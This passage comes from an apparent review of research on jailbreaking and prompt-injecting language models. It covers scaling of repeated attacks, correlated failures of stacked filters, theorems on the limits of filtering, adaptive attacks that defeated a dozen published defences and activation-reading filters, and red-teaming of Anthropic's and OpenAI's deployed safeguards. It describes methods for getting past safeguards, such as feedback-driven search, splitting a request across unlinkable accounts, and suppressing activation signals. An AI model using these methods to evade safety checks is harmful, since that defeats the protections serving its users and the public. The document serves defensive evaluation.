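In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) attributed this to a small number of extremely difficult requests, which hold down the average even though each individual request follows the independence formula. One model in the data, Llama 3 8B, had no such requests, and the attacker's success against it grew faster than a power law.

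This regularity lets testers predict a persistent attacker's success rate from a short test. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of less than 2 percentage points. The paper also found that a single-attempt test can rank attacks wrongly. Of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, the one that did worse on the first attempt had the higher success rate by the fifteenth.

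Researchers disagree about how far such forecasts can be extrapolated. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) found no clean power law in tests on small open models, because the exponent drifts as the number of attempts grows. In Biroli's model it drifts upward, so a forecast with a fixed exponent would eventually underestimate the attacker's success. The forecasts by Hughes and colleagues were indeed too low for the models that were easiest to break.

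In all these experiments, the attacker ignores the model's replies and keeps drawing random variations, whereas an adaptive attacker learns from the replies. Suppose an adaptive attacker's first attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and the attacker learns enough from each failure to multiply that chance by 1.1. After 60 attempts, the attacker has a 96% chance of having succeeded, compared with 6% if the chance per attempt had stayed at 0.1%.

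Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that an attacker with a fixed strategy succeeded on 47.2% of tasks, while one that learned only from whether the service allowed or blocked each request succeeded on 99.4%.

Randomness in a model's replies also makes known attacks look weaker than they are. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful reply only about 20% of the time. A fixed test that sends such a prompt once would usually record a pass.

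### Layers that fail together

If three filters each miss 10% of harmful requests, together they miss 0.1% when their errors are independent, but 10% when the same requests defeat all three. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same point about safety techniques in general.

For two filters with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the share of requests that gets past both is

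p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors on the same inputs. With two 10% filters this comes to 1% plus 9% times ρ. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate, to 1.9%.

Filters can have correlated errors even if their designs have nothing in common. Suppose one request in five is hard to recognise, and each of three filters misses half of the hard requests and none of the others. Each filter then misses 10% of all requests. Even if their errors on the hard requests are independent, all three miss 2.5% of requests, which is 25 times the 0.1% expected if their errors were independent across all requests.

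Software engineers met this problem decades ago, when they proposed having several teams write the same program so that one version's faults would not matter. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts how Eckhardt and Lee showed in theory that engineers cannot assume the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 and found that versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than independence predicted. Hatton later found that several versions could still be worth having.

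Reliability engineers therefore count failures with a common cause separately from independent ones. As *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) explains, even a small common cause can dominate the failure rate of combined barriers. If three filters each miss 10% of inputs, and 1% of inputs defeat all three for a shared reason while the remaining errors are independent, the joint miss rate is about 1.07%. Almost all of it comes from the shared weakness, so a fourth filter with that weakness would barely help.

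In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested the assumption on 560 harmful actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. The filters included language models acting as judges and a set of 174 fixed text patterns.

| Pair of filters | Miss rate of each | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
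| Fixed patterns and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges' errors had a correlation of about 0.43, while the errors of the patterns and the judge were almost independent, which suggests that mixing different kinds of filter helps. But improving one filter did not always improve the combination. The original patterns caught some actions that three judges together had let through. When Yang added more patterns, the pattern filter alone missed about a fifth fewer actions, but it caught no more of those that had got past the judges.

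Nobody was trying to evade Yang's filters, and an attacker who knew the patterns could write an action that matches none of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a whole stack of six filters directly, on a small open model, and succeeded on 57% of harmful requests. The best single filter allowed 65%. Attacking each filter separately and counting the requests that defeated all six had suggested a rate of 47% for the stack. The stack therefore lowered the success rate by 8 percentage points compared with the best single filter, less than half the 18 points expected from the separate tests.

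Much of the overlap came from the requests themselves. Controlling for how readily the undefended model answered each request removed 71% of the correlation between the six filters, though only 34% on a model with stronger safety training. Adding the large filter as a seventh layer cut the attack's success to 2%, but all seven layers together refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with 8% for the undefended model. The large filter alone reduced the attack's success to 3% and refused 26% of harmless requests.

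### Formal limits

Better engineering can reduce all these errors, but several theorems show that it cannot always eliminate them. The theorems depend on different assumptions, some of which fit commercial products better than others.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) studied filters that run much faster than the model and lack full access to its internal workings. They proved that, for some models, no such filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The result depends on the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic puzzles that nobody can solve in less than a set amount of computing time.

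The result for output filters is that, for any model, there is another of similar speed whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's outputs. This holds even when the filter has more computing time than the model. The result concerns outputs whose harm is hard to recognise, such as a business plan with a concealed bad effect, and not plainly harmful outputs, which are easy to filter.

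Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof may behave in contrived ways. They prove that some models cannot be filtered from outside, but not that any commercial model is one of them. The theorem also assumes that the filter has no inside access to the model, while some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters have some access because they read the model's activations.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, considered filters that judge what a text means or does. No algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is acceptable, so no filter can decide this for every program a model might write. Strictly, this applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory.

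Another result covers texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can disguise its answer in any reversible way, and that the filter has no information about which disguises the reader can reverse. Under these assumptions, a filter that must treat every disguised version of a text like the original has to allow everything or block everything. In practice, models do not perfectly follow instructions to disguise their answers, and attackers do not know every possible disguise.

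The same work describes a problem that remains even if a filter judges every message correctly. A user can ask several questions whose answers are individually harmless, then combine them into something harmful. A follow-up, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), proposed limiting how much forbidden information such answers reveal in total, and showed that stricter limits make the model less useful to honest users.

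A monitor that remembers earlier requests can catch this if it can tell which requests belong together. Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker can use identities the service cannot link, can retry, and can see what gets blocked, and that honest users ask for the same individual pieces. They proved that, for any fixed low rate of wrongly blocking honest users, the attacker's chance of success approaches 100% as retries increase, even against an ideal monitor with unlimited computing power. A useful defence is possible if the attacker cannot retry and honest users return under recognisable identities.

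*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives the most general result. For a model that can produce any finite text, a filter can block everything forbidden and allow everything else only if some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether it breaks the rule. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but may not exist for a rule about what a program will do when it runs. If none exists, every filter that blocks all forbidden texts also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. Those texts could still be a tiny share of what people actually ask for, and Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum average error rate and does not show that filters are ineffective.

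### Robustness as a cost

None of these theorems establishes how much effort a real attack takes, which matters even if every filter can be broken. Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate for a given use and a given adversary, instead of promising that a system will never produce a certain output.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. A filter that lowers p from 10% to 0.1% raises that number from 10 to 1,000. At five cents per attempt, the attack still costs only $50. But if the developer bans an account after ten blocked attempts, each account has about a 1% chance of success, and the attacker needs around 100 accounts. These would cost $2,000 at $20 each, and identity checks could raise the cost much further. In this example, most of the protection comes from combining the filter with the bans.

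Without such penalties, an attacker can keep trying for little money. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues spent $9 on a run that tried 100 variations of each request on GPT-4o, and they got answers to half of the requests. Sun and colleagues conclude that defenders need ways to link an attacker's identities or make new ones hard to obtain.

Attacks that take many attempts also give the developer more chances to notice them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) compared a monitor that sees one conversation at a time with one that also looks for related conversations. The first caught 75.0% of attack campaigns while refusing something in 2.72% of harmless conversations. The second caught 81.1–87.2% at similar false-alarm rates, and caught them earlier. Its advantage shrank when attacks made up a smaller share of conversations, as they would in a popular product.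 At a false-alarm rate near 3%, blocking would disrupt about 30,000 of every million harmless conversations, so a developer would probably use such a monitor to select cases for review instead.

The number of attackers matters too, particularly if AI makes it easy to run many attacks at once. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) found in a simplified model that a few more or better layers could offset exponential growth in the number of independent attackers. For example, one additional layer that stops 90% of attacks offsets a tenfold increase in attackers. This again assumes that the layers' errors are independent. If 1% of attacks exploit a weakness that every layer shares, 1,000 attackers will produce about ten successes no matter how many layers the developer adds.

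Sharing can also undo the protection that comes from attacks being hard to find. If an expert spends several weeks finding a universal jailbreak and then publishes it, other people can use it with almost no effort. The developer can force attackers to redo some of that work by finding and blocking the published attack, so the harm depends partly on how quickly the developer responds.

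## Adaptive attacks on published defences

Researchers have run both fixed and adaptive attacks against dozens of published defences to measure how much fixed tests miss. The adaptive attacks usually succeed far more often. Defences that stopped nearly every fixed attack have often failed against more than half of the adaptive ones, and sometimes against more than 90%.

### The precedent in image recognition

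Researchers who study image classifiers were the first to learn that published defences can fail against attacks designed to break them. An adversarial example is a picture with changes too small for a person to notice that cause a classifier to mislabel it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a decade in which research groups repeatedly proposed defences and other groups broke them. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten methods they tested for detecting adversarial examples.

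A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference. Attackers usually follow the gradient, a calculation of how each small change to the picture affects the classifier's error. Seven of the nine defences scrambled this calculation, so standard attacks failed. Pictures that fooled the classifier still existed, and attacks that worked around the scrambled gradient found them.

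By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test by their own inventors. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen of these defences and circumvented them all. The inventors had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own attack.

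One defence did withstand adaptive attacks. It trains the classifier on new attacks optimised throughout training, but it scales poorly to large models and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) showed that the same lesson applies to language models. Its attacks got past the safety training of models in the Llama, Claude and GPT families. Later attacks targeted defences added on top of that training.

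### Twelve defences

In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and twelve colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, released *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked twelve defences of four kinds. They tested two against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection, so the results cover hijacked agents much more than users who ask for forbidden help.

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside text so that the model keeps following it. RPO adds a passage optimised to make the model refuse known jailbreaks.

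Three other defences retrain the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers interrupts the internal activity that leads to harmful answers. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model to ignore instructions in the data it processes.

Four of the defences are filters: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The first three are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Google does not disclose how Model Armor works.

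The last two defences depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has presumably taken control of it. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time without the user's real request. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction for that action must have come from the outside text.

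### The attack loop

Nasr and colleagues describe all their attacks as one loop:

1. Propose some candidate inputs.
2. Score each one by how close it comes to the attacker's goal.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the way of proposing candidates, and start again.

They ran the loop in four ways. The first follows gradients, as attacks on image classifiers do. It works poorly on text because a word cannot change by a small amount the way a pixel can, and they used it only against RPO.

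The second method trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning. The model gets five tries at a case, receives the response and a score after each try, and repeats this in 32 separate sessions.

The third attack is a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts using the target's responses. A second model rates each new attempt from 1 to 10, because a record of only success or failure would not distinguish near misses from other failures. The search had up to 800 tries per case, though it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

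The fourth way is to ask people. More than 500 took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

### Fixed and adaptive success for the same defence

Most of the original papers reported attack success close to zero. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) lists StruQ, Spotlighting and PromptGuard among them. The first column below gives the original result where either paper states it. The second gives the result when Nasr and colleagues reran a standard fixed attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles email, travel bookings and other office tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the agent for every defence except MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

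| Defence | Originally reported | Fixed attack, rerun | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Near zero | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | – | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | – | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | – | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Near zero | – | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | – | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Near zero | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | – | 0% | 71% |
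| Model Armor | – | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Near zero | – | Over 80% |
| MELON | – | 0% | 89% |

The adaptive attacks succeeded at least 89% of the time against ten of the twelve defences. The rows do not rank the defences, because "success" means different things in different tests. Against StruQ, the attacker only had to make the model print a chosen phrase. The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on a task that the attacker substituted for the user's.

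The reruns also weaken some of the original claims. Spotlighting lowered the fixed attack's success rate from 30% to 28%, a difference too small to be meaningful in a test of about 80 cases. PromptGuard did only slightly better. The near-zero attack success rates first reported for both defences evidently depended on the model and attacks used in the original tests.

The defences did not make the attacker work much harder. Successful searches took a median of 13 tries with no defence and 14 to 46 with one, depending on the defence. PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. Protect AI's filter reduced the agent's usefulness just as much and stopped far fewer attacks.

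The choice of model sometimes mattered more than the defence. GPT-5 Mini without any defence resisted every fixed attack, but the search succeeded against it in 75% of cases. Spotlighting, which was useless on Gemini, cut that to 47%, and PIGuard cut it to 49%. Nasr and colleagues believe, but have not shown, that a larger budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini too.

### People against the automated search

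The contest and the search shared 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and a defence. Every scenario had at least one successful human attacker, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

The comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred contestants tried each scenario, while the search ran once on each. The results are closer when the search is compared with individuals. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two contestants.

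Most submissions failed even against undefended models, where the success rate ranged from 0% to about 29%, depending on the model and the task. MELON seems to have made attacks harder. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without it and 0.4% with it. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, succeeded more often with the PromptGuard filter (23.8%) than without it (9.3%). A filter that only blocks things can't help an attacker, so the two figures must come from different people, or from people who had more practice when they faced the filter. The MELON comparison has the same flaw, but differences between attackers are less likely to explain such a large drop.

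Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion about images therefore holds only partly for language models. One general loop, with small adjustments, defeated every kind of defence. But skilled people found attacks it missed, and Nasr and colleagues advise developers not to rely on automated tests alone.

### Were the attackers too strong?

A critic could object that no real attacker has these advantages. The search had access to each filter's confidence score as well as its verdict. The reinforcement learning attacker was given the section of each paper that explains the defence. The computing budget was not limited to what a criminal would spend.

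Nasr and colleagues answer that they were testing whether each defence works, not how much computation it takes to break. They follow a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows its design. They do not consider a defence secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day.

That standard is stricter than a developer needs, since attacks that take more resources are rarer. But the evidence suggests that attackers did not need the extra knowledge to succeed. Against MELON on a Llama model, a search that used no information about the defence succeeded in 76% of cases, and one that used its design succeeded in 95%. The contestants beat every defence without receiving confidence scores or knowing which defence, if any, they faced.

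Automated graders may also overcount successes, because an attack optimised for a high score may achieve one without breaking the defence. This happened in tests of StruQ, where the attacking model earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases, and human judges settled disputed verdicts in the contest.

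The study also leaves out defences in which an agent fixes its plan before reading any outside text, so that an injected instruction cannot add a step. Nasr and colleagues skipped these because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. That was reasonable for a study of how attacks adapt, but the "twelve out of twelve" result does not cover all the defences available in 2025.

### Learning or mere repetition?

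An adaptive attacker gets many tries as well as feedback, and either could explain a higher success rate. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) separates the two effects. It uses 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another, for instance to extract a password or get a bad paper accepted. The attacker has 15 rounds, with a memory of earlier rounds, while the defender starts afresh each time. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 battles.

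| Defender | Attack success in the first round | Within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

These figures alone don't prove that the attackers learned anything, since if each of 15 independent tries had a 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 14% of the time. So the researchers ran a control on three scenarios, giving attackers the same 15 tries but no memory of earlier ones. Attackers with a memory won 13 of 36 battles and attackers without one won none, so feedback accounted for the wins in these scenarios.

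The rates are much lower than those in *The Attacker Moves Second*, partly because the attacker had 15 tries instead of 800. The success rate was still rising in the fifteenth round. The attacking models also refuse some requests to attack, so people or models that refuse less often might succeed more often.

Jain and colleagues also saved 62 winning sequences of attacks and replayed them. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12% against the other two models. For example, sequences that had beaten Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114 trials, so GPT-5.4 would look nearly immune in a fixed test made from them. An attacker who adapted to GPT-5.4 beat it about twice as often.

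Claude and Gemini also had opposite weaknesses, which the overall rates don't show. In a larger follow-up, Claude gave away the password in 30 of 60 battles but never accepted the invented authority in the scenario about the paper. Gemini gave away the password in 3 of 60 and accepted the invented authority in 26 of 60. A paragraph telling the model to trust its original task over later additions stopped the attacks that relied on false authority but did nothing to protect the password.

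Memory also helps the defender. In a separate test on three scenarios, the attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defending model could see the earlier rounds. A real attacker can often avoid this by opening a new conversation.

### Filters that read the model's activations

Because text can hide its purpose, several academic filters read the model's activations instead. On standard attacks they perform well.

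JBShield raises an alarm only if it finds signals of both harmful content and an attempted jailbreak in the model's activations. Its developers tested it against an attack adapted to it and reported a success rate of 0%. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, tested it again on the same model, Llama-3-8B. Their first attack weakened the model's tendency to refuse but did not target JBShield, and it succeeded only 6% of the time. An attack that also suppressed the signal for harmful content succeeded 53.4% of the time, because the alarm needs both signals.

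Derya and Sunar calculated that rate from the 88 requests, out of 100, for which their method produced an attack. Across all 100 requests, it is 47%. JBShield's second stage, which adjusts the activations to push the model towards a safe answer, lowered the rate to 30.7%. When the researchers recalibrated the filter with more or fewer examples, the attack on the first stage succeeded between 44% and 64% of the time, so the weakness did not depend on a single calibration setting.

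Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four more filters of this type and their own, MTK, in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. They set each filter to flag about 5% of harmless prompts, then attacked it with a standard optimised jailbreak and with a version adapted to the filter. The table shows the share of attacks on Llama 2 that each filter caught.

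| Filter | Standard attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% |

On Vicuna, another open model, the first four filters caught almost none of the adaptive attacks. To succeed, an attack must both get past the filter and produce a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues estimated the chance of both, averaged over those four filters, at 60% on Llama 2 and 88% on Vicuna. They multiplied the two rates, which assumes that the filter catches successful and failed jailbreaks equally often.

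The attackers in both studies could read the model's parameters and knew exactly how the filter worked. That is realistic for an open model that anyone can download, but not for one behind a company's interface. The models are also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. The experiments show that reading activations isn't enough to make a filter robust, but they did not test a much larger model with a secret filter.

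### A pipeline of several layers

Most of these tests attacked one defence at a time. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline in *STACK*, a study led by the research organisation FAR.AI. The pipeline combined an open model with 14 billion parameters, a filter on the model's input and another on its output. The researchers set the filters strictly enough that the pipeline refused 15% of harmless requests.

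Fixed attacks got no seriously harmful answers to a set of requests about catastrophic misuse. An adaptive attack developed against the defence one layer at a time succeeded on 71% of the requests in the best of four runs. A version developed on a substitute pipeline succeeded on 33%, although the researchers chose the strongest candidates by testing them against the target's individual filters. They counted only answers that the grader gave its highest harm rating, so these success rates are unlikely to be the result of the grader overrating harm.

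### Defences that have held up better

The most promising candidates limit what an agent can do, even if an attack has manipulated the model, rather than trying to recognise the attack. Progent, for example, checks each action against a list of rules before the agent carries it out. CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from and prevents untrusted data from triggering sensitive actions. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's inventors recorded no successful injection of the kind it is meant to stop, and their agent completed 77% of its tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence.

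Narisetty and colleagues point out that nearly all such results come from fixed attacks, as did the evidence that had made the twelve earlier defences look strong. They therefore tested Progent against both a fixed attack and one they had adapted to it. Progent reduced the fixed attack's success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adapted attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

An adaptive attack should do at least as well as a fixed one, so the lower figure suggests that the paper's adaptive attack was weak. It was a single handwritten attack, tested on a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper describes the result as consistent with the idea that rules are harder to beat than filters, but does not claim to have established this.

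Rules of this kind also restrict only actions. They can stop an agent from sending money to a stranger, but they can't stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon. Developers still depend on training and filters to defend against jailbreaks.

Two filters that monitor a model's activations resisted adaptive attacks by their inventors. With MTK, the attacker's overall success rate was 17% on Llama 2 and 13% on Vicuna. Derya and Sunar designed RTV, which compares activity at three layers, to replace JBShield. Their best attack on RTV succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as many steps as their attack on JBShield.

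Both results need independent confirmation, because JBShield and most of the thirteen defences Tramèr tested had also passed their inventors' adaptive tests. MTK's result calls for particular caution because MTK ranks prompts by their similarity to known examples, and an attacker cannot calculate a gradient through a ranking. Zhang and colleagues had to use approximations. Several image defences looked strong because they also blocked gradients, until someone attacked them without gradients.

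RTV caught only 58% of the jailbreaks from an existing method that writes fluent, natural prompts, while JBShield caught 77%. An attacker facing RTV could switch to that method and skip the difficult optimisation.

Developers of newer defences for agents have started to run stronger tests. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes a defence that checks whether an agent's action stems from the user's request or from outside text. The paper tests it with an attack adapted from Nasr and colleagues, using 200 tries at each of 61 cases and a longer run of 500 tries on Gemini 2.5. AttriGuard let through far fewer attacks than the other defences compared, but some still worked when the attacker's aim fitted naturally into the user's task.

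Such comparisons can mislead when only some of the defences face attacks designed for them. *RATION* (2026), which tests another defence for agents with up to 200 tries per task, warns that the rival defences in its comparison faced attacks not adapted to them. Their results may therefore look better than they should.

A defence can also work much better against some attacks than others. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) presents SkillSonar, a guard for agents that load extra instructions and tools, and reruns the original attack procedure against the finished guard. The guard reduced the success rate of attacks on private data from 43.3% to 8.3%, but that of attacks that tamper with the description of the agent's task only from 53.3% to 43.3%. The attacker had only three rounds to improve.

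## Attacks on safeguards in deployed models

The researchers who broke academic defences mostly attacked small models and often knew exactly how the defence worked. Commercial products are harder targets because their filters are secret, their models are larger, and the company can ban an attacker or retrain a filter. Developers, paid outsiders and government institutes keep finding ways past their safeguards, but this takes much longer on the best-protected products than it did a few years ago.

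### Anthropic's filters against weapons questions

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers, after the "constitution", a written list of what the filters should allow and block. For chemistry, the list might allow questions about cleaning products and forbid questions about making a nerve agent. A language model uses the list to write many example conversations of both kinds, and Anthropic trains the filters on them. If the rules change, the company can generate new examples instead of waiting to collect real attacks.

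Anthropic first tested the idea with a bounty of up to $15,000. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons. None succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be usable. In February 2025 Anthropic put a more practical version online for a week as a public challenge with eight levels. Four participants passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

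The 2025 design had one filter for the user's message and another for the model's reply, and neither checked the two together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploited this. One scatters pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material so that the first filter does not detect it. The other gets the model to reply in disguised language that makes sense only to someone who has read the question.

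Their remedy is a filter that reads the reply as the model writes it, together with the message that prompted it. This filter uses 50% more compute than the 2025 design, so they added a first stage that needs little compute. In the final version, this stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to activations the model already produces. The probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a second filter, a small language model. The probe can flag exchanges on weak evidence because a flag only triggers the second check. The system then combines both scores, with nearly equal weight, to decide whether to block the exchange.

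The two stages also make fairly different mistakes. On about 7,000 saved attack conversations, the probe's and second filter's scores were less correlated than the scores of two language-model filters. Combining the probe with a language-model filter stopped more attacks than combining two language-model filters.

Paid red-teamers attacked four versions of the system. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

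| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Filter that reads the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| The same with a cheaper first filter | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

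The red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version. Their one high-risk attack took 30 hours to find and did not work on all eight questions.

The final version uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the first filter that read the whole exchange, and it would have refused about 0.05% of requests in a month of real traffic. The original 2025 system refused 0.38%. Anthropic's rebuilt version of that system refused only 0.073%, so much of the improvement came before the new design.

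The gain in robustness is less certain. If the final version were as easy to break as the 2025 design, the red-teamers would have found 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The bounty's rewards and questions also changed between versions.

A bounty's results also depend on who takes part. Participants found no universal jailbreak for the third version in 569,000 attempts, but expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found some, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

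Automated attacks have since become a bigger threat. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested an automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, against the biology filter Anthropic was using at the time. The attack adds text to a request and keeps adjusting that text until the filter lets the request through. On 25 harmful biology prompts, it got past the filter 92–100% of the time, depending on which of three Claude models was answering.

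That result comes from a small set of prompts, and it measures only whether the filter blocked the exchange, not whether the answer was useful to an attacker. Zhu and colleagues work at Anthropic, so they could query the filter as often as they liked. An outsider running the same search would trigger many blocks, giving the company a chance to notice and ban the account. Still, the filter on its own was a poor defence against a persistent automated attack, even though it had withstood most of its human attackers.

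### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tested Astra's training and its full set of safeguards separately. *Path to Astra* explains that OpenAI had concentrated on filters for GPT-5.6 and put more effort into training the model itself for Astra. To test that training, OpenAI removed the filters and sent fixed sets of jailbreaks, apparently about 400 prompts per category. The table shows the share each model refused.

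| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% |

These prompts targeted earlier GPT models, so the gap overstates Astra's progress. Astra's own scores are more informative, because half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts overall, so it must have refused at least 94.6% of those from the held-out attacker, even if it refused all the others. For cybersecurity, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 83%.

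Cybersecurity was Astra's weakest category, with about 34 failures in 400 prompts. Failures there could also do the most damage, because OpenAI rates Astra's hacking ability as Critical, the highest level on its scale. In a supervised test, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack on it without human guidance.

OpenAI also ran an adaptive test over several turns, in which the attacker read Astra's answers and changed its strategy in response. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models against attackers quite different from those used in its training. This is better evidence of robustness than the jump from 5.8% to 97.3%, because the attacker was responding to Astra instead of replaying prompts that had worked on earlier models. However, the attackers came from OpenAI's own exercises, and outsiders may think of methods that these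 attackers did not use.

OpenAI first tested the full system with known cybersecurity jailbreaks and systematic variations on them. None produced a working attack on a test in which models exploit flaws in browser software. Automated searches for new methods did find jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks. OpenAI says it has added mitigations and is still testing them against adapted versions of these jailbreaks.

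One part of the search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running a single chip for 23 years, excluding the computing time for the attacking models. The searchers could also read Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safety rules. Few outside attackers could run a search this large, and none should have that information. Still, the search found new jailbreaks, and there is no reason to think it found them all.

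Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, even though they could see which safeguard layer blocked each attempt, which ordinary users cannot. To meet the criteria, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then measured how much of the model's ability remained. The result therefore does not rule out jailbreaks that are narrower or that make the model much less capable. OpenAI does not state how many hours the firms spent, so their effort cannot be compared with the 1,736 hours spent on Anthropic's filter.

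SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested whether the safeguards blocked the right requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio had marked for refusal, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The 17.1% of requests that Astra did not refuse may not all be dangerous. In its earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio noted that the answers that got through varied substantially in risk. SecureBio also chose which requests deserved refusal, and OpenAI's policy may allow some of them. In OpenAI's own test, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe biology prompts even without filters. Companies that report near-perfect refusal rates measure them against their own rules, and outside experts may disagree about which requests should be refused.

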